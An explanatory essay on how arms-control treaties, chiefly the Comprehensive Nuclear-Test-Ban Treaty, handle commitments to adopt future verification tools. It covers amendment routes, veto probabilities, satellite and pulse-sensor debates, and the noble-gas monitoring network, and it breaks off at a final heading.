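# Treaty clauses that commit parties to adopt future verification technologies

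## What a clause about future verification tools has to settle

An arms-control treaty normally limits something, such as the number of missiles a state may own, and sets out how the states bound by it, the States Parties, will check that everyone keeps to the limit. The checking measures (sensors, inspections, data exchanges) make up the treaty's verification regime. States also watch one another with their own satellites and other instruments, which work without the observed state's help. Diplomats call these national technical means.

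Governments may want a limit now while the instrument that would check it is still a prototype. They can go without the limit until the instrument is ready, sign with weak checks and hope for better ones, or write a clause that commits them, more or less firmly, to adopt tools that do not exist yet once they are ready. Several nuclear treaties contain such clauses. Anyone drafting an agreement to limit AI development faces the same problem, because some of the tools for checking how states use AI chips are unfinished.

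In a hypothetical case, two rivals, Aldova and Brenn, want to stop building long-range cruise missiles but keep building short-range ones in the same factories. Satellites can watch the factory gates but cannot see into a closed crate. Engineers in both countries are working on a gate scanner that would show only a green light for a permitted missile or a red light for a banned one. It works on some crates in the laboratory. Nobody knows whether it will work at a real gate in winter, or whether a clever operator could get more information from it than the colour of the light. Aldova doubts Brenn's word, and Brenn fears spying because its factories also build its newest radars. Both would like to sign a treaty this year.

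### Where the rule sits

Drafters spread verification rules over several documents, and the choice of document determines how hard a rule will be to change. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) has the full range of such documents, and its procedures for changing them, described below, are unusually explicit. The treaty is not in force because some of the 44 states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it, so nobody has yet changed it by these procedures.

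Article IV, in the body of the treaty, names four ways of detecting an explosion: seismic waves, sound in the ocean, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive traces. The International Monitoring System (IMS) is the worldwide network that uses these methods. An annex to the treaty's Protocol lists the stations. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* places the technical requirements that a station must meet in operational manuals, a level below the annex.

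Changing the body of the treaty requires an amendment. A majority of States Parties must support calling an Amendment Conference. At the conference, a majority of all States Parties must vote yes and none may vote no, and every state that voted yes must then ratify the amendment. According to an article-by-article analysis carried by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this gives each state two vetoes, since it can vote no or vote yes and never ratify. Once the conditions are met, the amendment binds every State Party, including those that stayed away, so all members stay under the same rules.

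The annexes to the Protocol and two of its three parts can also be changed by a faster route, called a simplified change, if the matter is only administrative or technical. The Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, has 90 days to recommend for or against a proposal, and states then have 90 days to object. If none objects, the recommendation stands, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the states are notified, or about a year after the process begins. Silence counts as consent, as it does under tacit acceptance (a rule that a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline), but objectors cannot exempt themselves. If any state objects, the proposal goes to the Conference of the States Parties, which seeks consensus and, if there is still none after 24 hours, can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting.

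The manuals are the easiest to change because no state holds a veto and no parliament has to vote. The treaty's technical staff rewrite them and the Council approves the new text, by 34 votes of 51 if it treats the matter as one of substance.

A seismic station can be moved by simplified change if the states directly affected agree, but Article IV requires an amendment to add or delete a monitoring technology in the IMS. Aldova and Brenn face the same choice on a smaller scale. If the body of their treaty names "gate scanners", replacing the scanner with a better device will require the approval of both parliaments. If the body mentions only "agreed gate equipment" and an annex describes it, a joint commission can swap one device for another. Brenn will want the description in the body of the treaty if it can get it there.

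### The six questions

Drafters of a clause about future tools have to settle six questions, whatever level the clause sits at. If they leave one out, the treaty's general rules apply, and usually nothing changes.

1. Which tool? The clause can name the gate scanner, describe a job ("equipment able to tell the two missile types apart in a closed crate"), or mention only "new technologies". A name ages badly. A loose phrase allows Brenn to argue that it never promised anything in particular.
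2. What test must the tool pass? This is validation: showing by agreed tests that the scanner catches violations reliably, raises few false alarms and does not expose unrelated secrets. "Effective" is not a test. "Detects 95 of 100 banned missiles, with at most one false alarm in 200 crates" is part of one.
3. Who decides that it has passed? A formal decision by a named body that the technology works well enough to be required is a readiness finding. Diplomats on a joint commission could make it, or a panel of engineers, or an outside agency.
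4. By what vote? Between two parties a vote means that both agree. The only ways round Brenn's veto are a neutral third member or a rule that silence means yes.
5. What happens if nobody decides? This is the default. If the clause is silent, the old checks continue, and delay serves whichever side dislikes the scanner.
6. What must the parties then do? They may have to install scanners within six months and let the other side's technicians service them, or they may only have to meet and talk.

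A readiness finding, a calendar date or a missed deadline can each serve as the trigger, the event that makes the new obligation start.

Under the test-ban treaty's simplified procedure, the Council's recommendation determines what happens to a proposal if no state objects within 90 days, so a proposal the Council recommends rejecting fails in that case. Someone must also decide whether a change is technical enough for this procedure. The Council decides first, and the Conference decides if a state objects. As the FAS analysis points out, a state may object solely on the ground that a change does not qualify, without disputing its merits.

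### How strong the duty is

The duty in the sixth question can be anything from a meeting to an installation date. In rising order of strength:

- A duty to review. "The parties shall meet every five years and consider new verification technology." The test-ban treaty has one in Article VIII, under which a conference ten years after entry into force must take new scientific and technological developments into account. Brenn breaks such a duty only by refusing to hold the review.
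- A duty to cooperate in examining. "The parties shall jointly test the gate scanner." Now Brenn must send engineers and lend crates. Paragraph 11 of the test-ban treaty's Article IV is of this kind. Brenn could examine in good faith for twenty years and accept nothing.
- A duty to accept once approved. "Each party shall install any scanner that the joint commission has approved." Brenn gives its consent on the day it signs, to a machine it has not seen.
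- A duty to adopt by a date. "Each factory gate shall have a scanner by the first day of the fifth year." An empty gate on that day is a breach, whatever the excuse. If the engineers have failed by then, both states are in breach, or both install a scanner that does not work.

The order holds only if the other answers stay the same. A duty to accept whatever the commission approves looks far stronger than a duty to run joint tests, but if Brenn has a veto on the commission, the commission may never approve anything. Joint tests on a fixed timetable, with published results, could then put more pressure on Brenn than the duty to accept what the commission approves.

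### Why states hesitate

Reluctance to promise acceptance in advance need not be a sign of bad faith. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model in which one state may arm and another may monitor it. In each period the arming state (here, Brenn) can pay a cost $k$ for a chance $\lambda$ of acquiring new weapons. The monitoring state, Aldova, notices the attempt with probability $\tau_c$ if Brenn stays closed and with a higher probability $\tau_o$ if Brenn opens itself to monitoring. With Aldova's own instruments alone, a deal can hold if and only if

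$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W_n - V_p)$$

The right side is Brenn's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times what it gains by being newly armed ($W_n$) rather than punished ($V_p$), minus the cost of trying. The left side is what Brenn risks. $S$ is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both states the costs of arming and conflict. Brenn loses its share if the weapons programme succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and Aldova notices the attempt. The factor $\delta$ discounts the next period relative to this one. Better detection raises the left side, so no deal holds below some minimum level of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

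If satellites fall short of that minimum, Brenn has to open up. If opening up did not weaken Brenn militarily, the model would always yield a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because monitoring could be made as close to perfect as the deal needed. But inspectors see other things too. Past some level of openness, Aldova would do better by exploiting what it has learned, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the bargain. This upper limit on openness is the security requirement. A deal with cooperative monitoring exists only if the minimum is below this limit.

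In an invented example, a deal requires catching at least 60 per cent of violations, and satellites would catch only 30 per cent. Inspectors on the factory floor would catch 90 per cent, but they would also see the radars, and Brenn could not tolerate the exposure from inspections that caught more than 50 per cent. No level of inspection would therefore make a deal possible. A scanner that shows only a coloured light reveals much less for each violation it catches, so Brenn might tolerate a detection rate of up to 85 per cent. Any rate between 60 and 85 per cent would then allow a deal.

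In the first round of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in 1980–83, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" and later concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. In the second round, in 1985–87, the United States asked for access to one production facility and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit the treaty to this change and to a Soviet reassessment of how much information inspections would give away.

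Their other cases show the opposite. Britain between the world wars resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks had fallen. Iraq obstructed visits to presidential palaces and security offices in the 1990s, after the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. But the evidence rests largely on what officials said about the risk of spying, and officials who oppose a deal for other reasons can always cite that risk. Earlier scholars treated domestic politics as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics is so difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe. This is plausible, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart in any single negotiation. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that the espionage problem matters but starts by asking why adversaries negotiate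 at all.

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss clauses about future tools, but their argument applies even more strongly to them. Brenn can judge today what an inspector with a notebook would see, but not what a scanner built in five years will reveal, or what Aldova's analysts will by then be able to extract from its readings. If Brenn promises now to accept the scanner, it does so without knowing how much it will expose. The validation test therefore needs its third part, on unrelated secrets. The model also supports the part on false alarms. Its main version assumes there are none, but Coe and Vaynman note that a higher rate makes a deal harder to sustain, since a state that complies may be punished anyway.

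They suggest that a third-party monitor could ease the problem by reporting only on compliance. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the experience in Iraq suggests that this may be difficult. The same doubt would apply to any outside laboratory that Aldova and Brenn asked to certify their scanner.

### Why they sign anyway

Refusing the clause carries risks too. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, notes that states negotiate with the information they have and that unpredictable things happen afterwards. A state that expects its benefits to shift may refuse to commit at all, and a treaty with an end date insures it against being stuck. Her model predicts that states will use finite terms more often when uncertainty is greater and when they are more risk-averse, and less often when such terms are burdensome. A random sample of agreements from the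 four main areas of international relations supported these predictions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states forswear nuclear weapons, fits the pattern. The American draft of 1965 and the Soviet draft of 1967 both provided for a treaty with no end date. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the 25-year term was added because the United States' European allies explicitly demanded it, worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies.

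Koremenos's findings support clauses about future tools only by analogy, because an end date lets a state leave its commitments, while these clauses add to them. The broader scheme in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) offers a closer analogy. It separates adaptive flexibility, such as an escape clause that lets a member deal with a special shock while the rules stay the same, from transformative flexibility, which lets the institution itself change through renegotiation or an expiry date. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson links each type to a kind of uncertainty, with transformative flexibility needed when everyone faces the same unknown and adaptive flexibility needed when the unknown concerns particular members.

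Aldova and Brenn face both kinds of uncertainty. Neither knows whether the scanner can tell two missiles apart, and a clause that changes the verification regime once they find out deals with that. Only Brenn has to worry about whether the scanner would expose the radars, so it needs something closer to an escape clause, perhaps a right to shroud certain crates or to offer another way of checking them.

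Timing gives Aldova its own reason to insist on a clause. Before signature, Brenn wants the missile ban and will make concessions to get it. Once Brenn has the ban, it has less interest in helping with the scanner. Even a hedged promise secured before signature is therefore worth more to Aldova than an invitation to talk later.

Aldova and Brenn would most likely agree to use Koremenos's end date as the default. The joint commission decides whether the scanner is ready by applying a written test. Both sides must agree, and Brenn may shroud its radars. If the commission has not found the scanner ready after five years, the missile ban expires unless both governments renew it. Brenn keeps its veto over the scanner but risks losing the ban by using that veto. Aldova also risks losing the ban if engineers try in good faith and still can't make the scanner work.

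## The test-ban treaty's duty to examine new monitoring methods

Aldova and Brenn could let their missile ban lapse if the scanner never came. Members of the 1996 test-ban treaty face no such pressure to adopt new monitoring methods, because Article IX gives the treaty unlimited duration. Even if they ignored every new method, the ban would continue with the same four kinds of monitoring station. The main safeguard against this is Article IV, paragraph 11, which obliges members to help examine new methods.

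### What paragraph 11 requires

In the first of the paragraph's two sentences, each State Party "undertakes to cooperate" with the treaty's organization and with the other members (*Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, published by the preparatory organization, CTBTO, 2022). This is binding language. The drafters used "should" when they wanted something softer, as in paragraph 29 of the same article, under which members should first try to clear up suspicions among themselves.

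Members must cooperate in the "improvement of the verification regime", a phrase broad enough to cover anything from better software to better seismometers. They must also cooperate in examining the "verification potential" of additional technologies, meaning whether these could help with verification. The treaty does not name an examiner, set a timetable or require published results, so a few technical workshops might satisfy the duty.

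The treaty gives electromagnetic pulse and satellite monitoring only as examples, introduced by "such as", so a member can also propose a method that nobody had thought of in 1996. The aim is to develop specific measures "when appropriate", but no body is responsible for deciding when that is. The measures must also make verification more "efficient and cost-effective". Opponents can therefore cite the treaty when they argue that a new method costs too much, which was the main objection to satellites in the negotiations.

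Under the clause's second sentence, measures "shall, when agreed, be incorporated" into the treaty or its Protocol under Article VII or, if appropriate, go into the operational manuals. The drafters did not define "agreed", which could simply mean the vote that Article VII already requires. The US government's article-by-article analysis, posted by FAS, seems to follow this reading. The word could also refer to an earlier political agreement that obliges members to complete the formal steps. On that reading, a state that joined a consensus to buy satellite images and then voted against the amendment would arguably be in breach. A state that withheld its agreement from the start would not be in breach on either reading.

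The paragraph states what members must do and gives examples of tools they should look at. Apart from the remark about cost, it sets no test for validating a tool, and it names no one to decide whether a tool is ready. It also provides for no automatic change if nobody acts.

### Why it names two methods that the network lacks

A nuclear explosion in the air gives off gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from air molecules. The moving electrons radiate a short, intense burst of radio waves, called an electromagnetic pulse, which distant sensors can pick up. Satellites can detect the explosion's flash and can also photograph tunnels, drilling rigs and craters on the ground.

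Both ideas reached the negotiators early. In May 1994 Russia submitted a six-page working paper, *CTBT monitoring using measurements of electromagnetic pulse* (Russian Federation, 1994), at the talks in Geneva. *Verification of a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty from Space* (Jasani, 1994) is a preliminary study of the satellite option, written the same year for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

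China went furthest, wanting the IMS to include internationally funded satellites built for the treaty and about 60 ground-based pulse sensors. According to UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations, China argued that both technologies were essential for detecting explosions at high altitude or in space, and that the pulse network would be fairly cheap. China and Pakistan also argued that the two methods together would make infrasound stations unnecessary.

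The two proposals failed for different reasons. Most delegations thought a dedicated satellite system was far too expensive and expected the treaty's organization to get what it needed from national and commercial satellites. Only Pakistan supported China's satellite proposal. The pulse sensors attracted wider interest, but lightning also produces radio pulses, and delegations worried about false alarms. China suggested that software could distinguish lightning from a nuclear explosion, but other experts doubted it. The negotiators left both methods out, on the understanding that members could still use such data from national or civilian sources.

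The debate over satellites involved spying as well as cost and lightning. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how China and Pakistan wanted to keep national technical means out of the treaty, since only a few states had good ones. According to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996), China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued on 6 June 1996 that IMS data should be the primary basis for requesting an inspection because the treaty's own technical staff would calibrate and certify the stations. He said national technical means could at most supplement those data, because countries' capabilities varied so much. But everyone accepted that satellite information was useful. A state that wanted satellite evidence but rejected evidence from national satellites therefore had little choice except to ask for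 international ones.

According to the Acronym Institute, the Clinton administration had heard that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable before the Senate unless they could use national means. The United States and Russia expected to add their own satellite data to the findings of the treaty's monitoring network. They opposed a shared satellite network, citing its cost and the skill needed to interpret the images.

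Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks, left out both technologies and wrote in the provision on improving the verification regime. China eventually accepted this. After giving up on satellites, China also dropped its objections to infrasound, as did Pakistan. By 1 August, Sha was listing the monitoring system among the issues on which China had shown flexibility, in a speech reported in the United Nations' *United States Calls on Disarmament Conference to Accept Draft Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

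The two methods seem to be in paragraph 11 because China, their sponsor, lost the argument over them. China got similar treatment when it wanted to keep "peaceful" nuclear explosions legal for uses such as mining. The treaty bans them but lets a review conference consider allowing them, and many delegations saw this kind of compromise as a way for China to save face. The duty to examine the two methods again may also have been a sensible response to both objections, since satellites get cheaper and software gets better at recognizing lightning. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that the delegations that opposed the methods in 1996 expected to adopt them later.

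### Three routes, and some side doors

An agreed measure becomes binding through an amendment, the simplified change procedure or the operational manuals. Which route applies depends mostly on whether the measure introduces a new kind of technology.

Under paragraph 23, adding or deleting a monitoring technology in the IMS takes a full amendment, which can be vetoed both at the vote and at ratification. It also needs a conference, which is held only if a majority of members tell the Director-General within 30 days of the proposal's circulation that they support considering it further. A member that doesn't reply therefore counts against the proposal.

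Under paragraph 24, members can use the simplified procedure to change the number of stations for a given technology, or a station's location, type, name or host state, if the states directly affected agree. The Director-General must supply a technical evaluation, a statement of the cost and a report on whether those states consent. The Council should as a rule also recommend that these changes take effect as soon as the Director-General announces their approval, rather than after the usual 180 days. A sixty-first infrasound station could thus be authorized in about six months if nobody objected, but adding the first electromagnetic pulse sensor would need an amendment.

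Paragraph 23 explicitly requires a treaty amendment to add a new monitoring technology, and the US analysis carried by FAS supports this reading. The 1997 Acronym Institute account incorrectly states that the Executive Council could add satellites or pulse sensors by consensus, without a full Amendment Conference.

Paragraph 23 covers only the IMS, but adding an on-site inspection technique also requires an amendment. The CTBTO text of Article VII allows simplified changes to Parts I and III of the Protocol and to its annexes, but not to Part II, which lists the techniques that inspectors may use.

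The third route, through the operational manuals, allows only limited changes. A manual can specify a more sensitive seismometer or better criteria for screening out earthquakes, but it cannot add satellites to the IMS.

There are also ways for new methods to get in without any of this:

- A member can give the International Data Centre, which processes the network's data, its own software for calculating things that the manual does not cover. The Centre installs it, but the results count as that member's product and not the Centre's.
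- A member can offer data from a national station outside the IMS, as a "cooperating national facility". The Acronym Institute found it unclear whether this could extend to satellites. Probably it can't, because the technical staff must certify that the facility meets the manual for an IMS facility, and there is no such manual for satellites.
- A member can base a request for an on-site inspection on its own satellite data, since paragraph 37 admits national technical means.

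The last of these leaves the most room for new monitoring methods, but it is usable only by states that own satellites or can buy and interpret good images. China had proposed international satellites to avoid this inequality.

### The arithmetic of one veto

How hard is it to get a vote with no objections? Suppose that there are $n$ parties and that each votes no with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody votes no is

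$$P = (1-p)^n$$

If each of the $n = 178$ states has a $p = 0.01$ chance of blocking the proposal, it survives about 17 per cent of the time ($0.99^{178} \approx 0.167$).

The treaty had 178 ratifications in 2024, and a few more or fewer would hardly change the result. About a decade earlier, the South China Morning Post reported 159. The number would be higher at any vote on an amendment, because members can amend the treaty only once it is in force, and that requires ratification by nine states that are not among the 178. Membership would therefore be at least about 187.

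| Chance that each party votes no | Survival with 178 parties | Survival with 187 parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 41% | 39% |
| 1% | 17% | 15% |
| 3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

With 178 parties, a proposal has an even chance of passing only if each party's probability of voting no is below about 0.4 per cent.

The assumption that states decide independently is certainly false, because they consult each other and vote in groups. If the 178 parties made up ten blocs, each of which decided as one and had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the proposal would survive about 90 per cent of the time. But most members would never object to a better sensor, while a few with large military programmes might well do so, and one state determined to object would be enough to block the proposal. If eight states each had a 22 per cent chance of objecting and the others had none, the expected number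 of objections would be about the same as before, but the survival rate would fall to about 14 per cent.

Nobody has data for $p$, since no amendment has ever come to a vote. The closest evidence is the vote that adopted the treaty itself. India blocked consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted for it, 3 voted against and 5 abstained. Under its own amendment rule, the treaty would have failed. Using the share of votes against, 3 out of 166 or 1.8 per cent, as $p$ in the formula gives a survival rate of about 4 per cent. The comparison is loose, because states that have joined a treaty are friendlier to it than states that have not.

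Every state that voted yes must then ratify the amendment, but the others need not, so its sponsors should want a bare majority of yes votes and many abstentions. With 178 parties, a majority is 90. If each of 90 governments has a 99 per cent chance of getting the amendment ratified, the chance that all of them succeed is about 40 per cent, and the chance that the amendment passes both the vote and ratification is roughly 7 per cent. On the same assumptions, the chance of passing both is under 3 per cent if all 178 vote yes.

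If each of the same 178 states had the same 1 per cent chance of objecting, a simplified change would almost certainly pass. There is an 83 per cent chance that at least one state would object, but an objection only sends the proposal to the Conference. If every state voted there, it would take 60 votes against to defeat the proposal, and the expected number is fewer than two.

### Is it only an agreement to agree?

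The second sentence of paragraph 11 comes close to being what lawyers call an "agreement to agree", a promise so open that nobody can break it. It sets out what members must do with measures they have already agreed on, and Article VII would have required much the same.

The first sentence is different because international courts treat duties to cooperate and negotiate as binding, though limited. In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice, in an opinion on railway traffic between Lithuania and Poland, held that a duty to negotiate requires parties to pursue talks as far as possible but does not require them to reach agreement. Its successor, the International Court of Justice, added in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969 that the talks must be meaningful, which rules out insisting on a position without considering any change to it.

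The Court's 2014 whaling judgment is probably closer to paragraph 11, since it concerned scientific methods. Japan was killing whales for research, and the International Whaling Commission had recommended considering whether non-lethal methods would suffice. The Court held that Japan's duty to cooperate with the Commission required it to give due regard to such recommendations, but not to follow them. By analogy, if the test-ban organization recommended a trial of satellite imagery, a member would have to consider it seriously and have reasons for turning it down.

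A member that opposes satellite monitoring does not breach paragraph 11 by voting against it because of the cost, if it has first sent experts, shared data and read the results. If it instead ignores every invitation and refuses to discuss the subject, it is very likely in breach. A member that attends everything but has decided in advance to reject every method is a harder case. The North Sea standard would count against it, but that standard is for negotiations about a settlement, and paragraph 11 requires less, only cooperation in an examination.

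It is hard to see how a court could read paragraph 11 as requiring that examination eventually lead to adoption, given its qualifiers "when appropriate" and "when agreed". Those who want to argue for such a duty can cite the Court's July 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which read the duty to negotiate disarmament in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a duty to achieve a result. But in that case the Court could identify a definite result, nuclear disarmament.

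A breach would also be difficult to pursue. Under the treaty's Article VI, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if the parties to it consent. The Conference or the Council can request an advisory opinion, but only with the General Assembly's authorization. The Conference has a stronger tool in Article V, which lets it restrict or suspend the treaty rights of a member that fails to fix a compliance problem when asked. It is unclear from the text whether these rights include the member's vote at an Amendment Conference, and a state about to lose its veto would contest the suspension.

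In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorizing two mills on a shared river. Argentina received a declaration of the breach, but the mill already operating stayed open. A duty like the one in paragraph 11 has some value because it can embarrass a state that will not take part, but it will not get sensors installed.

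### Thirty years without entry into force

This duty does not yet bind any state. Paragraph 11 applies to each "State Party", and a state becomes a party in the full legal sense only when the treaty is in force for it. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies it. The listed states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

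China was among those that insisted on a strict rule. In his speech of 6 June 1996, Sha said that every state technically capable of a nuclear explosion had to join before the treaty took effect, and he opposed a proposed "waiver clause" that might have weakened this requirement. Any of the 44 can therefore prevent the treaty from taking effect. According to the South China Morning Post report, eight had not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty was still not in force in March 2026, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre.

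If the treaty's entry into force is delayed, states that have ratified can hold conferences under Article XIV on how to speed up ratification. These conferences decide by consensus and can't change the list of 44 states that must ratify.

Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That may rule out a nuclear test, but it doesn't oblige the state to help examine new monitoring methods such as satellites.

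The procedures for change are also unavailable, because Article VII allows proposals for both amendments and simplified changes only "after the entry into force". There is no Conference to review new technology or to set up the Scientific Advisory Board that Article II permits. Instead, a Preparatory Commission is preparing the verification regime to be ready when the treaty enters into force, which means building the network described in 1996. The totals that CAPSS gives for 2026 (170 seismic, 11 hydroacoustic, 60 infrasound and 80 radionuclide stations) are those the negotiators agreed on. The manuals are the main exception, since they are still drafts that the Commission can revise as techniques improve. The first Conference will have to approve them.

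Satellite monitoring has developed outside the treaty. Commercial companies began selling high-resolution images in 1999. After North Korea's test of September 2017, Teng Wang and colleagues used radar satellites to measure how the mountain above the explosion had shifted, and published the results in *Science*. The delegations that expected the organization to get its satellite information elsewhere were largely right that it would be available. The United States also carries detectors for nuclear explosions on its GPS satellites, as a national system.

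There has been less reason to press for electromagnetic pulse sensors. They are best at detecting explosions in the air or at high altitude, and no country has openly tested in the atmosphere since China did in 1980.

Low-key discussion of new monitoring methods continues. The Commission holds regular science and technology conferences, and a collection by the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) includes a chapter on emerging verification technologies and the governance they would need first. But this examination is voluntary, and no new technology has been added to the IMS.

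A recent dispute suggests what an extra method might add. The United States alleged that China had carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. In February 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the preparatory organization, replied in a statement quoted by Iran Daily that the IMS had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test. He said the system could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The alleged yield was in the hundreds of tonnes, so the event could have been too small for the network to detect.

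Outside analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, looked for other evidence, including satellite imagery, and found no sign of a test. They thought that if China had conducted one, it must have muffled the explosion, for instance by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A satellite section in the IMS would probably not have settled the matter, since the images the analysts already had were not enough. Pulse sensors would have been even less useful for an explosion deep underground. Inspectors on the ground might have found something, but CAPSS notes that the inspection rules do not apply until the treaty enters into force.

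## Tools named in a treaty but switched on later

A seismometer can detect an underground explosion, but radioactive gas leaking from the ground is much better evidence that the explosion was nuclear. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty wanted gas detectors in the monitoring network in 1996, although hardly any existed outside laboratories. The Protocol requires forty stations to have them from the start and leaves whether to equip the other forty to a later decision. The treaty mentions satellites and electromagnetic pulse sensors only in the clause that requires parties to examine new methods.

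A year later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, adopted a similar clause. States would let the Agency collect air, water and soil samples over wide areas to look for secret nuclear plants, but only after its governing board had approved the method. Most of the forty gas detectors are now running, but the Agency does not appear to have used wide-area sampling under its clause.

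### Why xenon reveals an underground test

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms, and some of the fragments are radioactive isotopes of xenon. Xenon is a noble gas, so it hardly ever reacts with anything. If an underground explosion is well contained, its radioactive dust stays below ground, but xenon can pass through rock and sediment and drift away on the wind.

The detectors measure four isotopes. *The International Monitoring System's noble gas network* (Auer, 2014) gives their half-lives and describes them as among the most abundant fission products that last long enough to be found far away. If an isotope has a half-life of $T$, the share left after a time $t$ is $2^{-t/T}$. The figures below ignore the xenon that decaying iodine adds.

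| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 2 days | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 3% | 1 part in 100 billion | effectively none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 53% | 1.2% | 3 parts in 100 million |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 77% | 16% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | 89% | 44% | 4% |

Nuclear reactors release the same xenon isotopes as bombs but in different proportions, because reactor fuel stays in place long enough for the longer-lived isotopes to build up. A sample containing all four isotopes can therefore show whether the xenon came from a reactor or a bomb. After two weeks the xenon-135 is gone, and the comparison is weaker.

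Another source of confusion became apparent only when the network began measuring xenon more intensively. Plants that make radioactive isotopes for medicine can emit xenon isotopes in proportions indistinguishable from those of an explosion, according to *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020). These plants irradiate uranium only briefly, so their xenon is about as young as a bomb's.

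### Forty stations at the start, forty by later decision

Paragraph 10 of Part I of the Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, *The International Monitoring System and International Data Centre Functions*, requires all 80 radionuclide stations to be able to detect radioactive particles. Forty of them must also be able to monitor "relevant noble gases" when the treaty enters into force. The Preparatory Commission recommends which forty, and the Conference of the States Parties approves the list at its initial session. At its first regular annual session, the Conference must decide on a plan for extending gas monitoring to the whole network, and the Director-General must report on how to do it.

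Paragraph 10 describes what the tool must do and leaves the technical requirements to an operational manual. It also names the body that decides and the meeting at which it must do so. Under paragraph 4 of the same Part, a state that hosts a station must agree to the equipment changes needed to meet agreed requirements, which means the host gives much of its consent in advance.

Paragraph 10 sets no deadline for completing the extension and provides no default if the Conference cannot agree on a plan, so without agreement the other forty stations would continue to collect only particles. The words "plan for implementing" suggest that the Conference decides when and how to extend gas monitoring rather than whether to, but a plan could take decades.

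Naming the tool in the treaty helped most by making the vote easier to win. The Conference can adopt the plan by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. A technology that the treaty does not provide for needs an amendment, which any one member could defeat. The treaty had 179 ratifications by August 2026, according to Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*.

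This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because xenon is a radionuclide and radionuclide monitoring is one of the four methods in Article IV. Without paragraph 10, supporters could still have argued that gas detectors only improved existing stations and so needed just a simplified change. Opponents would have called them a new technology that needed an amendment, a dispute that paragraph 10 settled in advance.

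Paragraph 10 may also cover argon-37, which the network does not yet monitor. This gas forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock, and inspectors plan to measure it during on-site inspections. The 2020 paper argues that scientists should assess how much argon-37 comes from reactors and other human sources before anyone recommends adding it to the network. Because paragraph 10 uses the phrase "relevant noble gases" and does not mention xenon, members could arguably add argon-37 without an amendment.

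### The International Noble Gas Experiment

Noble gas detection technology "hardly existed" in 1996, according to the CTBTO's August 2010 article *Noble gas detection system reaches maturity*. In the article, Matthias Auer, the physicist in charge of building the radionuclide network, said that the equipment of about ten years earlier was used only in laboratories and was not really suitable for treaty monitoring. Through the International Noble Gas Experiment, experts from member states and the CTBTO worked to turn laboratory equipment into machines that could work in the field.

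Several countries built their own xenon detectors, and the network adopted three designs, the Swedish SAUNA, the Russian ARIX and the French SPALAX. All three draw in air, separate the xenon with activated charcoal and measure its radioactivity. They run automatically and collect each sample for 12 or 24 hours. Some identify the isotopes by the energy of their gamma rays, and others by detecting a beta particle and a gamma ray emitted together.

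In 2014 Auer put the detection limit at 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or one atom decaying per cubic metre every 83 minutes. He had earlier described the sensitivity as enough to detect a tenth of a gram of radioactive xenon spread evenly through the atmosphere.

The organization certifies each installed system separately, so it did not have to choose a single design. Before certification, a system runs for several months in a final test phase while sending data to Vienna. It must meet requirements for technical function, sensitivity, communications and data availability. A Swedish system in Charlottesville, Virginia, was the first to pass, on 19 August 2010, nearly 14 years after the treaty opened for signature. Using designs from three countries, including Russia, probably makes it harder for a suspicious government to dismiss the results as fabricated by another state.

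Those requirements set no limit on false alarms. If the treaty had contained one, emissions from medical-isotope plants might have kept the detectors out of the network for years. Instead, the organization installed them and has studied the background since. The European Union has funded background measurements since 2008, and Japan has added support. In 2025 three transportable systems were operating in Japan, at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka.

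### What the network saw of North Korea's tests
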